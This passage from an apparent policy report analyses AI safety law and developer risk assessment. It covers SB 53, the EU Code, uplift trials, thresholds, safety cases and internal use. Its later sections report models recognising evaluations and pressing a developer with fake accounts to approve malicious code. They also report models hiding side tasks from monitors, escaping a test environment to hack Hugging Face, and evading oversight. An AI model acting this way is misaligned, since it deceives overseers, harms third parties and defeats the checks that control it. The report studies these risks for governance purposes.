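Since the company makes that last decision itself, the search may identify fewer risks than the long list of examples suggests. The requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities gives the company a defensible reason to drop many of them. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter favour a strict reading, and want the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". On that view, a harm that older chatbots could cause just as easily is not systemic, however common it becomes.

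### Five hard cases

The table applies both definitions to five cases and gives the wording that decides each one.

| Case | The three US states | The EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand separate suicides linked to a chatbot | No: not a "single incident" | Signatories must consider it under public mental health, but can probably reject it as not specific to "high-impact capabilities" |
| A $900 million theft that a model carries out alone | No: not "more than" $1 billion | Yes, if the model hacks its way in on a large scale: cyber offence |
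| One model helps forty unconnected attackers, who each kill two people | No: not a "single incident" | Yes, if it helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Mass political manipulation | No: not one of the three listed kinds of conduct | Yes: harmful manipulation |
| A human-directed cyberattack in which the model does most of the work | No: the attack has "meaningful human oversight" | Yes, if large and sophisticated: cyber offence |

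The suicides would not meet the American definition even if they counted as one incident, because encouraging a suicide is not among the listed crimes. It is less clear whether they would meet the European definition. A company could argue that much weaker chatbots pose the same danger, but the Code lists the ability to manipulate and persuade among the sources of systemic risk, and a more capable model may be better at both.

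The theft itself falls below the threshold. But a model that can steal $900 million on its own can very likely steal $1.1 billion, so the developer would struggle to deny that it faces a foreseeable risk above the threshold. Other damage from the same incident also counts. If the theft also destroyed computer systems worth $150 million, the total would be $1.05 billion and the incident would qualify.

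The forty attackers kill 80 people in total, but no more than two in any incident. An earlier version of SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025, referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That would have covered one group carrying out forty attacks under a common plan, though perhaps not forty strangers. If a model gives expert-level help with nerve agents, its developer must also consider whether the next attacker could kill 51 people. If the model only helps with guns and knives, the American definition does not apply, but a European signatory would have to consider the danger when searching for further risks.

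A model could swing a national election without meeting any part of the American test for harm. EU rules cover this, but only where the distortion is "strategic", so a chatbot that mistakenly gives voters the wrong election date does not qualify.

The result for the cyberattack is the hardest to accept. Suppose a criminal targets a hospital network and supervises a model as it finds the weakness, writes the code and runs the attack, and 60 patients die. The attack falls outside the definition because the criminal supervised it. It would probably be covered if the criminal typed one instruction and left the model alone for a week. The statute gives no test for when oversight stops being "meaningful". The July version avoided the problem by counting any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". A careful developer would still assess the danger, since a model that does most of the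 work under supervision may soon be able to carry out the attack unsupervised.

### The dispute over a narrow definition

Industry groups pressed for a narrower definition of catastrophic risk while SB 53 was before the legislature. The Business Software Alliance's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter from a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that companies could not measure their models against the bill's August wording. The group thought "materially contribute" was too broad and perhaps impossible to determine, and it also objected to "assist in" and "evade". It warned that vague terms would lead companies to report too many incidents without making anyone safer. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) called the definition "vague and overly broad".

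Lawmakers gave them part of what they wanted by removing assistance with cyberattacks, replacing "limited human intervention" with the stricter test of no meaningful oversight, and cutting "scheme, or course of conduct". Lawmakers kept "materially contribute" and "evading". Over the summer, the casualty threshold had dropped from more than 100 people to more than 50, which broadened the definition.

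Clarity and cost are reasonable grounds for a narrow definition, since each additional harm would need its own thresholds, safeguards and assessments. Another reason is marginal risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argues that each listed kind of conduct used to require expert knowledge, which a frontier model can now supply to anyone. On this view, a law about frontier models should focus on what only they make possible.

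Luskin considers the threshold too high, arbitrary and difficult to prove, and asks whether it covers human error or a flaw in a model's design. She is concerned about employees, because California uses nearly the same definition to decide which of their warnings to protect. An employee who foresees forty deaths may have no protection under SB 53 unless the company has also broken the act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* is less critical. It calls the definition relatively broad because the danger need not involve a clear breach of the law, but notes that the definition covers only very large harms from certain types of risk.

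A wider objection is that the definition leaves out harms that are slow or spread over many victims. The committee's own analysis lists deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and lost jobs among the risks that have already had effects, and describes loss of human control as less established. SB 53 therefore omits several harms that are already occurring, even though it covers some risks that are less well supported by evidence.

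Supporters can answer that other laws deal with those harms. SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so a family keeps any claim it may have over a suicide. Its ban on local regulation of frontier developers covers only catastrophic risk, so it leaves cities and counties free to act on other matters.

This answer is less convincing for cyberattacks. The committee itself cited them as something that once took a skilled computer scientist and that a frontier model now makes easier. An untrained criminal who directs such a model gains that advantage, so excluding human-directed attacks does not follow from the committee's reasoning.

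California has no scheduled review of its definition of catastrophic risk. The Department of Technology reviews other definitions in the law each year, but not that one. New York's office, from 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency, from 2029, must publish annual reports that include any changes they recommend to their states' laws, and they could recommend changing the definition.

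## Risk assessment

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can guide a beginner through growing a virus. A risk assessment estimates how likely and how bad the resulting harm would be, given who can use the model, what attackers would try and how well the safeguards hold. A very capable model may pose little risk if people who would misuse its abilities can't access them.

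Anthropic sells one model in two forms that illustrate the difference between capability and risk. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so without their safeguards they would have the same abilities. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. One capability evaluation can cover both forms, but each needs its own judgement of risk.

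### From a list of dangers to a decision

A full assessment has eight steps. Suppose an invented company wants to release a model that is good at biology.

1. Identify the risks. The company lists the ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm. One is that it helps someone make a biological weapon.
2. Write a threat scenario. Staff describe who would do the harm and where the model would help. Here it is a biology graduate with little laboratory experience who tries to grow a known virus.
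3. Set a capability threshold. Before testing, the company decides how much help would make the scenario realistic enough to require safeguards.
4. Test the model, with enough effort to draw out its full ability. The testers conclude that, of 1,000 such graduates, one would succeed alone and three would succeed with the model.
5. Judge the safeguards. Red-teamers attack the company's filters, which stop nine attempts in ten.
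6. Estimate the residual risk. If 100 people a year try, the unprotected model would add 100 × (0.003 − 0.001) = 0.2 successful attacks a year. The filters cut that to 0.02, or one extra attack every fifty years.
7. Compare the estimate with an acceptance criterion. The company decided in advance to accept no more than 0.01 extra attacks a year, so the model fails.
8. Decide. The company can restrict access, cancel the release, or improve the filters until they stop 95% of attempts, which would bring the figure down to 0.01. If it improves the filters, it assesses the risk again.

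Only the fourth step tests the model's abilities. The number of would-be attackers comes from other sources and in practice is mostly a guess. Developers therefore tend to describe the overall risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic describes the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5.1's help with known chemical and biological weapons as low, "but still not negligible".

The table matches the steps to the EU Code of Practice and to the topics that a framework must cover in California and New York.

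| Step | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Commitment 2 | No topic; the statutes fix the list of catastrophic risks |
| Write threat scenarios | Commitment 2 | No topic |
| Set capability thresholds | Measure 4.1, as "systemic risk tiers" | Capability thresholds |
| Test the model | Commitment 3 and Appendix 3 | Assessment against the thresholds; use of outsiders |
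| Judge safeguards | Commitments 5 and 6 | Safeguards; use of outsiders |
| Estimate residual risk | Commitment 3 | Review of assessments and safeguards, in part |
| Apply an acceptance criterion | Measure 4.1 | No topic |
| Decide | Measure 4.2 | Review before release or extensive internal use |

The Code's text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, commits signatories to lighter tests throughout the model's life, in addition to the full assessment before release. Signatories choose and justify in advance the points that trigger these tests, which might be a certain amount of training compute, a stage of development or a new group of users. If the results look worrying, the company must widen the assessment or start a full one.

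A company could satisfy California's SB 53 by describing its tests without stating how much risk it considers unacceptable. In practice, the European requirement to state that limit may bind the company in California anyway. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring the risk down. SB 53 doesn't require that promise, but it makes the promise enforceable by requiring developers to comply with their own frameworks. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework also covers both regimes.

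A weakness of the promise is that OpenAI judges what is acceptable. OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm and adds "appropriate safety margins", but the public document contains no number like the 0.01 in the example.

### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its full ability. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on a weapons test even if it is capable of answering, so the report would greatly understate what the model can do for an attacker who gets around the refusals. Testers can reduce this problem by using a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. They can also give the model search tools, more time to reason and help from people who know how to prompt it.

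Anthropic found that refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's results in the expert exercises and in the automated tests on known weapons. It took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. It also warned that some of the errors that made the model look less dangerous may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the released model.

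Better prompting or tools can also make a model more capable months after its release, without further training. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do. But it also uses low-resource automated tests to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, which works only if a low score means low ability. It adds safety margins to allow for ability the tests miss. If a score of 80 would worry the company, it might investigate at 60. The right margin depends on how much better the model will do when other people use it, which nobody knows on release day.

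High scores can also mislead. A model can pass a multiple-choice virology test without being much use to a terrorist, because the task the test stands in for takes months and a laboratory. OpenAI therefore treats a pass as a reason to look further, with expert red-teaming and more expensive tests by outsiders, and then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment".

### When a trial cannot settle the question

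An uplift trial tests the threat scenario more directly by comparing people who use the model with people who don't. Suppose a company recruits 80 people with basic training in biology and gives them a proxy task, a harmless laboratory exercise that needs some of the same skills as making a weapon. Forty work with ordinary internet access, and four of them succeed (10%). The other forty also have the model, and ten succeed (25%). The company has set its capability threshold at a gain of 20 percentage points.

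The observed gain is 15 points, but with groups this small, luck could account for a lot of it. The usual formula for the difference between two proportions gives a standard error of

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 40 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 40) ≈ 0.083, or 8.3 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

15 ± 1.96 × 8.3 ≈ −1 to +31 points.

The data are therefore compatible with a model that gives no help and with one that gives 50% more help than the threshold allows. The trial doesn't establish whether the model has crossed the threshold.

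The same trial can lead to opposite decisions under different rules. Under a precautionary rule, the company treats the threshold of 20 as crossed unless the evidence rules that out. The top of the trial's interval is 31, so the company must apply the safeguards. Under a burden-of-proof rule, the company treats the threshold as not crossed until someone shows that it has been. That would require the bottom of the interval to be above 20, but it is −1, so the company may release the model without the safeguards.

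The rules also give companies different incentives to pay for testing. The company would need about 430 people in each group, more than ten times as many, to bring the top of the interval below 20 at the same success rates. A company under the precautionary rule might pay for that trial, because a clear result could free it from costly safeguards, but a small, noisy trial is better for a company under the burden-of-proof rule.

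Precaution also has drawbacks. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the cyber filters on Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and concedes that the filters will continue to block some harmless requests. A precautionary rule that relies on weak tests could heavily restrict nearly every new model, including models that would mostly help defenders and medical researchers.

The American statutes don't specify which rule applies. The Code leans towards precaution. Its recitals give the precautionary principle an "important role" where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment. OpenAI has adopted something close to a precautionary rule. It says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg Government news item, that the company was already planning as though new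 models could pose a "high" risk.

### Anthropic's biology tests

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and its legal framework both include two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

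For CB-1, Anthropic ran three automated tests on Mythos 5.1 and set a mark for each, above which it considers a result notable.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on acquiring a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades the screening by firms that make it to order | All five criteria met for all 10 pathogens | All five met for 1 of 10 |

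Anthropic concluded that the model "may" cross CB-1 and, as with earlier models, treated it as though it did. The safeguards include filters that monitor conversations in real time, controls on who can get exemptions from the filters, payments to people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the weights. The exact scores matter less under this precautionary rule because the safeguards are in place whether or not the model crosses the threshold.

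The CB-2 decision relied much more on human judgement. Biologists who tried to plan an attack with the model rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for insights that few experts could provide.

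In a separate exercise, five teams that each combined biologists with experts in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. These two teams did slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without specialists beat one of them on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the non-specialists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

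That is close to what CB-2 describes, although the specialists in the exercise were not necessarily world-leading and the task was defensive. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch, including doses it had guessed. Anthropic held this conclusion "with some uncertainty" and still restricted access to some research biology functions.

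Anthropic made a similar decision in November about its next model, Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise with viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. No plan so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again found that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It released the model to everyone as Fable 5.2 and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), as Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

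Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents closely, agreed with the decision but complained that the assessments are "ultimately a function of vibes", and asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The question is fair, because if nobody outside Anthropic can say which result would have changed the decision, the threshold relies mostly on the company's own conscience to restrict it.

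Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, to the general public, citing a "large increase in capabilities". It instead offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

### OpenAI's tiers and Google DeepMind's alerts

Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has one framework for legal compliance and another for its own purposes. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework sets out three tiers for every risk on the EU's list except harmful manipulation. For biology and chemistry, a model is in Tier 2 if it gives beginners meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is in Tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can engineer a biological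 threat from start to finish without human help.

OpenAI estimates severity and probability for three of the four risks on the EU's list, but calls its approach to the fourth, harmful manipulation, "exploratory". It argues that it can deal with influence operations better by monitoring the model in use than by testing it before release. This argument has some merit, because a persuasive paragraph looks the same whether it belongs to an advertisement or an influence operation, and only the campaign around it shows the difference. But monitoring detects a campaign only after it has begun, and the Code calls for an assessment before the model reaches the market.

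The unreleased model Astra, which led OpenAI to pause some of its training in August 2026, shows how the company applies a threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The top cyber tier in the legal framework illustrates what counts as critical. At that tier, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

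OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The paused training included its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI said that Astra "may meet" the threshold, whereas eWeek's headline used "reach" and The Next Web wrote that Astra had "neared" it. These wordings imply different levels of capability, but under a precautionary rule the company's obligations are the same.

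Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold below each one. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company examines it more closely. In its August 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the company concluded that the model had enough knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to reach the alert threshold for helping attackers with few resources. It had not established whether the model had also reached the critical level, and it released the model with additional safeguards as a precaution. The alert gives the company time to act only if models improve gradually enough to reach the alert threshold before the critical level.

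### Safety cases

Whereas the methods above look for signs of danger, a safety case is a document in which the developer must show, with arguments and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases. If a step in the argument fails, the developer has not shown that the system is safe enough, even if no test has found a problem.

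OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, introduced safety cases into the company's own process. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

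Anthropic's risk reports already look much like one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about models that might act against their developer's wishes in eight numbered claims. The third is that severe misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is "very unlikely" to be affecting the model's behaviour everywhere without Anthropic having noticed. Four narrower claims support it, covering experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, the training of the current models, and the results of the latest alignment assessment, which tests how a model tends to behave.

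This structure lets a reader find the weakest part of the argument, which a bare statement that the risk is low would not. For example, if the model behaved well in the alignment assessment because it realised it was being tested, the fourth supporting claim is much weaker, and the reader can ask whether the other three are enough.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against using safety cases to decide when companies must stop, mainly because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". He adds that a review before deployment would not prevent the theft of a company's research and may come too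 late.

The second objection applies to relying on safety cases alone, and a company could answer it by also reviewing training and security, as OpenAI proposes to do for training. The first is harder to answer. If no convincing case is possible, a strict reviewer would reject every dangerous model, which is what someone with Westover's worries should want. But he predicts that reviewers won't be strict. Whether they are depends on who they are and whether they have the power to reject a model. The American statutes don't require a safety case, so they leave both matters to the companies.

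### Tests that have stopped measuring anything

A test becomes saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a merely competent one. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the experts' average on the virology questions, and further gains would be little evidence of how useful the model is to an attacker. Anthropic plans to retire the test on evading DNA screening for a different reason: the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept designs that would not.

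Saturation can also give a company a reason to set aside a bad result. On a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. Both reasons are reasonable, but if Anthropic had applied the precautionary rule as it did for CB-1, it would have treated the threshold as crossed until a better test ruled that out.

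Better tests exist, but they are slow and expensive, and models improve while they run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, makes a similar point about the field as a whole in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It says that progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, particularly as dangers now emerge during development.

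### Thresholds that move

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them when a model gets close. Anthropic revised two in the period covered by its August report, one for the automation of AI research and the other for new biological and chemical weapons. A revision may be an improvement, since early thresholds were often vague and testing may show a developer that it set one in the wrong place. But the person who judges this works for the company that would have to pause or pay for safeguards if a model crossed the threshold.

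A small difference can matter a great deal at the threshold for automated research. In September, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold because the company had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing its researchers. Mowshowitz reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly.

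The two measures may differ, since research can speed up without an equal rise in the pace of progress. If they are close, then, as in the uplift trial, the best estimate is just below the threshold and the range extends far above it. Under its stated practice, OpenAI would treat such a model as having crossed the threshold.

Developers reply that they know the technology best and that they publish the reasons for their changes. They also let outsiders check some of their judgements. Anthropic, for example, reports that METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 produced findings consistent with its own. Outside testing can catch measurement errors, but the company still decides how to interpret the results.

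### Models that recognise tests

A test of how a model behaves is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it, and recent models often work out that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the British institute AISI, reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in an AISI trial. This does not show that the model was sure or that it acted differently as a result, but it left the testers with almost no cases in which the model hadn't considered the possibility.

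Anthropic's own figures come from a different method, in which an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states and a second model judges whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema argues that Anthropic leaves out the direction and size of the effect. The audit would still be mostly sound if awareness made the model behave slightly better in a few cases, but it would be worth very little if the effect were large.

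The dispute over Mythos 5 shows why the missing figure matters. During an AISI security test in July 2026, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement might disappear in real use if it came from the newer models being better at noticing tests rather than from better training.

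Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the July test and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. So a developer can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought nothing was real, since a model may think the same when the victims are real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

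A model that recognises a capability test could also deliberately do badly on it. Anthropic says it found no such underperformance when it monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1. It also found that the model was among the best it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Monitoring that finds no problems is therefore less reassuring than it would have been for an earlier model.

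Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty. In its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, it tells the model to act the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In its August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than it believes. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, in which models did things that their developers' earlier assessments had given little reason to expect.

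## Risk from models used inside the company

California's SB 53 does not require a developer to publish a transparency report on a model until it deploys the model. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but excludes cases where the third party mainly helps to develop or evaluate it. A company could therefore let all its employees use a new model for a year without publishing a transparency report on it, even though some of the most serious risks arise during internal use.

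One risk is theft of the model's weights. They are on the company's computers from the moment training ends, so delaying the release does not reduce this risk. A thief who copies them gets the model without the filters and account checks that surround the released version.

Another risk is what the model does on the company's own systems. Developers use their models as agents that write code and run experiments, and these agents need access to internal software, passwords and computing power. A model with aims of its own could use that access to disable the monitoring or plant a hidden flaw in its successor. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test environment, not from a customer's computer. California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols.

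A company can also use a model to develop its successor faster. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it internally to double the pace of research, and releases it in July. By then the company has done a year's worth of research in six months, and the next model may be nearly ready before the public reads about the first.

Misuse is less likely inside the company, because it has fewer employees than customers and has vetted the employees. An assessment for internal use therefore needs to focus on the model's own behaviour and on security.

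### What the state laws require

Two of the ten topics in a Californian framework deal directly with internal use. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A model might do this by switching off a log or hiding its reasoning from a monitor. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links this wording to growing concern that advanced systems could evade the controls meant to govern them.

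The company does not have to test a model before staff use it, or hold it back after a bad result, unless its own framework requires it. The same is true for release.

Doubling the pace of research is not in itself a catastrophic risk under the statute's definition. A company has to consider faster research only where it could foreseeably lead to an incident that meets the definition, so it could probably omit from its assessment how much its models speed up its own work.

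Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a portal that accepts both these summaries and incident reports. New York imposes nearly the same duty from 2027, but the AGORA and New York State Senate texts differ on who controls the schedule and who may see the result.

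| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule other than three months | The developer chooses a "reasonable" one and informs Cal OES in writing | The developer requests a reasonable one, and the state office must agree |
| Access within the office | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff authorised to know |
| Sharing with other agencies | The sharing clause covers incident and employee reports but omits these summaries | The office may share them and must consider sending them to the attorney general |
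| State's annual report | Covers critical safety incidents | May also cover anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety |

In California, a developer could tell Cal OES that it will report once a year. Cal OES has no express power to refuse, although a court might find the schedule unreasonable. Even under the three-month default, if staff start using a model just after the company submits a summary, the state may not hear about it until the company has begun to replace the model.

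The word "any" leaves another gap, because the statute requires a company to summarise the assessments that exist but sets no minimum number. A company that promises quarterly assessments in its framework must carry them out and summarise them, but one that is vague about timing might have little to send.

### How much use is "extensive"

SB 53 does not define "extensively". The word limits only the first of the two framework topics, the review before a decision. The second topic and the duty to send summaries cover internal use at any scale. A company can therefore decide that a small trial is too minor for a formal review, but its framework must still explain how it manages the risk.

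If fifty researchers in a company of several thousand people use a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training, that use looks limited unless they are designing the next model. The law may also not cover the checkpoint. On a literal reading, a checkpoint saved after 8 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model because it has not passed the 10^26 threshold, but one saved later in the same training run, after 1.1 × 10^26 operations, is.

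A team of agents is harder to classify. One employee might start 200 copies of a model and leave them working around the clock for a week. The model would have only one user, but it would do 200 × 168 = 33,600 hours of work, or nearly 17 years' worth for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. That would reasonably count as extensive use, particularly if the agents can change the company's code.

The third case is a model that only grades training data. It scores the answers of another model, which learns to give answers that score well. The grader has no access to company systems, and few people look at its output. The company could also argue that this is development rather than use, since the statute's definition of catastrophic risk lists the two separately. But the grader may make millions of judgements, and any flaw in them can pass into the model being trained.

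Counting users would probably miss the second and third cases, which are two of the main ways a model could do damage before release. A better test would consider how much work the model does, what it can access, and whether its output shapes another model. New York's office could adopt such a test by rule. California has no agency with that power, so each company in effect supplies its own definition. A company that puts its definition in its framework must follow it, but the definition could be as narrow as "available to more than half of all staff".

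### What the EU Code asks before a model reaches the market

Under the EU Code of Practice, the full risk assessment and the Model Report are due before a signatory places a model on the market. A company could also include its own staff's first use of a model among the points that trigger the Code's lighter tests. The Code's rule against continuing with unacceptable risks covers developing and using a model as well as selling it.

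The Code therefore applies earlier than SB 53 and with more force, but its fullest requirements still depend on a sale. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers and sold only weaker ones might never reach the deadline for fully assessing its best model.

### Reviews and waiting periods

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced new steps in November 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described a review that takes place before staff use a model. The company therefore makes a decision before many more people, and the agents they run, gain access.

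The weak point is the research stage before the review. If researchers can use a new model to help build the next one while it still counts as "research", an unreviewed model could speed up their work. Whether the process prevents this depends on how OpenAI distinguishes studying a model from using it for work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make models more powerful. He presented the wait as an experiment.

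Two weeks gives testers time to find serious problems before the model touches its successor, but it slows research very little, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose a new model arrives every 90 days, the old one makes research 1.8 times as fast as unaided work, and the new one makes it twice as fast. Without a wait, the company does 90 × 2 = 180 days' worth of unaided research per cycle. With the wait, it does

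14 × 1.8 + 76 × 2 = 177.2 days' worth,

a loss of less than 2%. The measure is better understood as a safety check than as a brake.

Neither company had to take these steps, and SB 53 would make them enforceable only if they formed part of the company's framework.

### What confidentiality gains and costs

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their internal risk assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists removing this requirement among the changes lawmakers made in response to the bill's opponents. The summaries required instead are confidential and exempt from California's public-records law.

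New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers assessments of internal use submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. Someone who requested the summaries could argue that they aren't exempt. A court would more likely treat the reference as an error, since the same law requires the office to set up a confidential way to submit them.

There are good reasons to keep these summaries secret. An honest summary might say that the company's monitoring misses a certain kind of behaviour, or that a particular team's access to the weights is too loose. Publishing that would help thieves steal the weights, and perhaps help future models, which train on public text, evade the monitoring. Rivals would also learn how quickly the company's research was moving. If a company expected publication, its lawyers would remove anything useful, but it can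 be frank with an office that keeps the summary confidential.

Secrecy allows a company to be candid, but the company may still choose to say little. The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers the summaries, but it can be enforced only if someone notices a false statement. ARI expects enforcement to depend on journalists and the attorney general, among others. Journalists cannot see the summaries, and the attorney general may not see them either, because California's sharing clause does not cover these documents.

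Brookings describes the quarterly summaries as part of a "continuous feedback loop" between companies and regulators, but the statute provides only the reporting half of that loop. It requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers send, but not the summaries. It also doesn't expressly authorize the office to demand the full assessment or tell a company to change anything. The summaries could still be valuable if Cal OES has staff who can read them critically and compare them across companies.

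Officials do not have to say how many summaries they have received, or from whom. Cal OES could probably publish a list of the companies that have filed without revealing what they wrote, which would at least show whether they were meeting the basic duty to file. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported the state's position that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. The public still cannot tell whether OpenAI had warned the state in its summaries that something like it might happen.

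As a compromise, the state could publish combined findings, as it must do for incidents, but this is difficult because there are so few large developers that readers could often guess which company a finding described. Some material is clearly safe to publish, however. For example, Anthropic has voluntarily reported what it found when it monitored its staff's use of a model.

### The proposal to delay new models in AI research

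In November 2026 the state recommended going well beyond summaries. Its recommendations include independent testing at every stage of training and development, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues had also named recursive self-improvement that month as a challenge California would have to address beyond SB 53.

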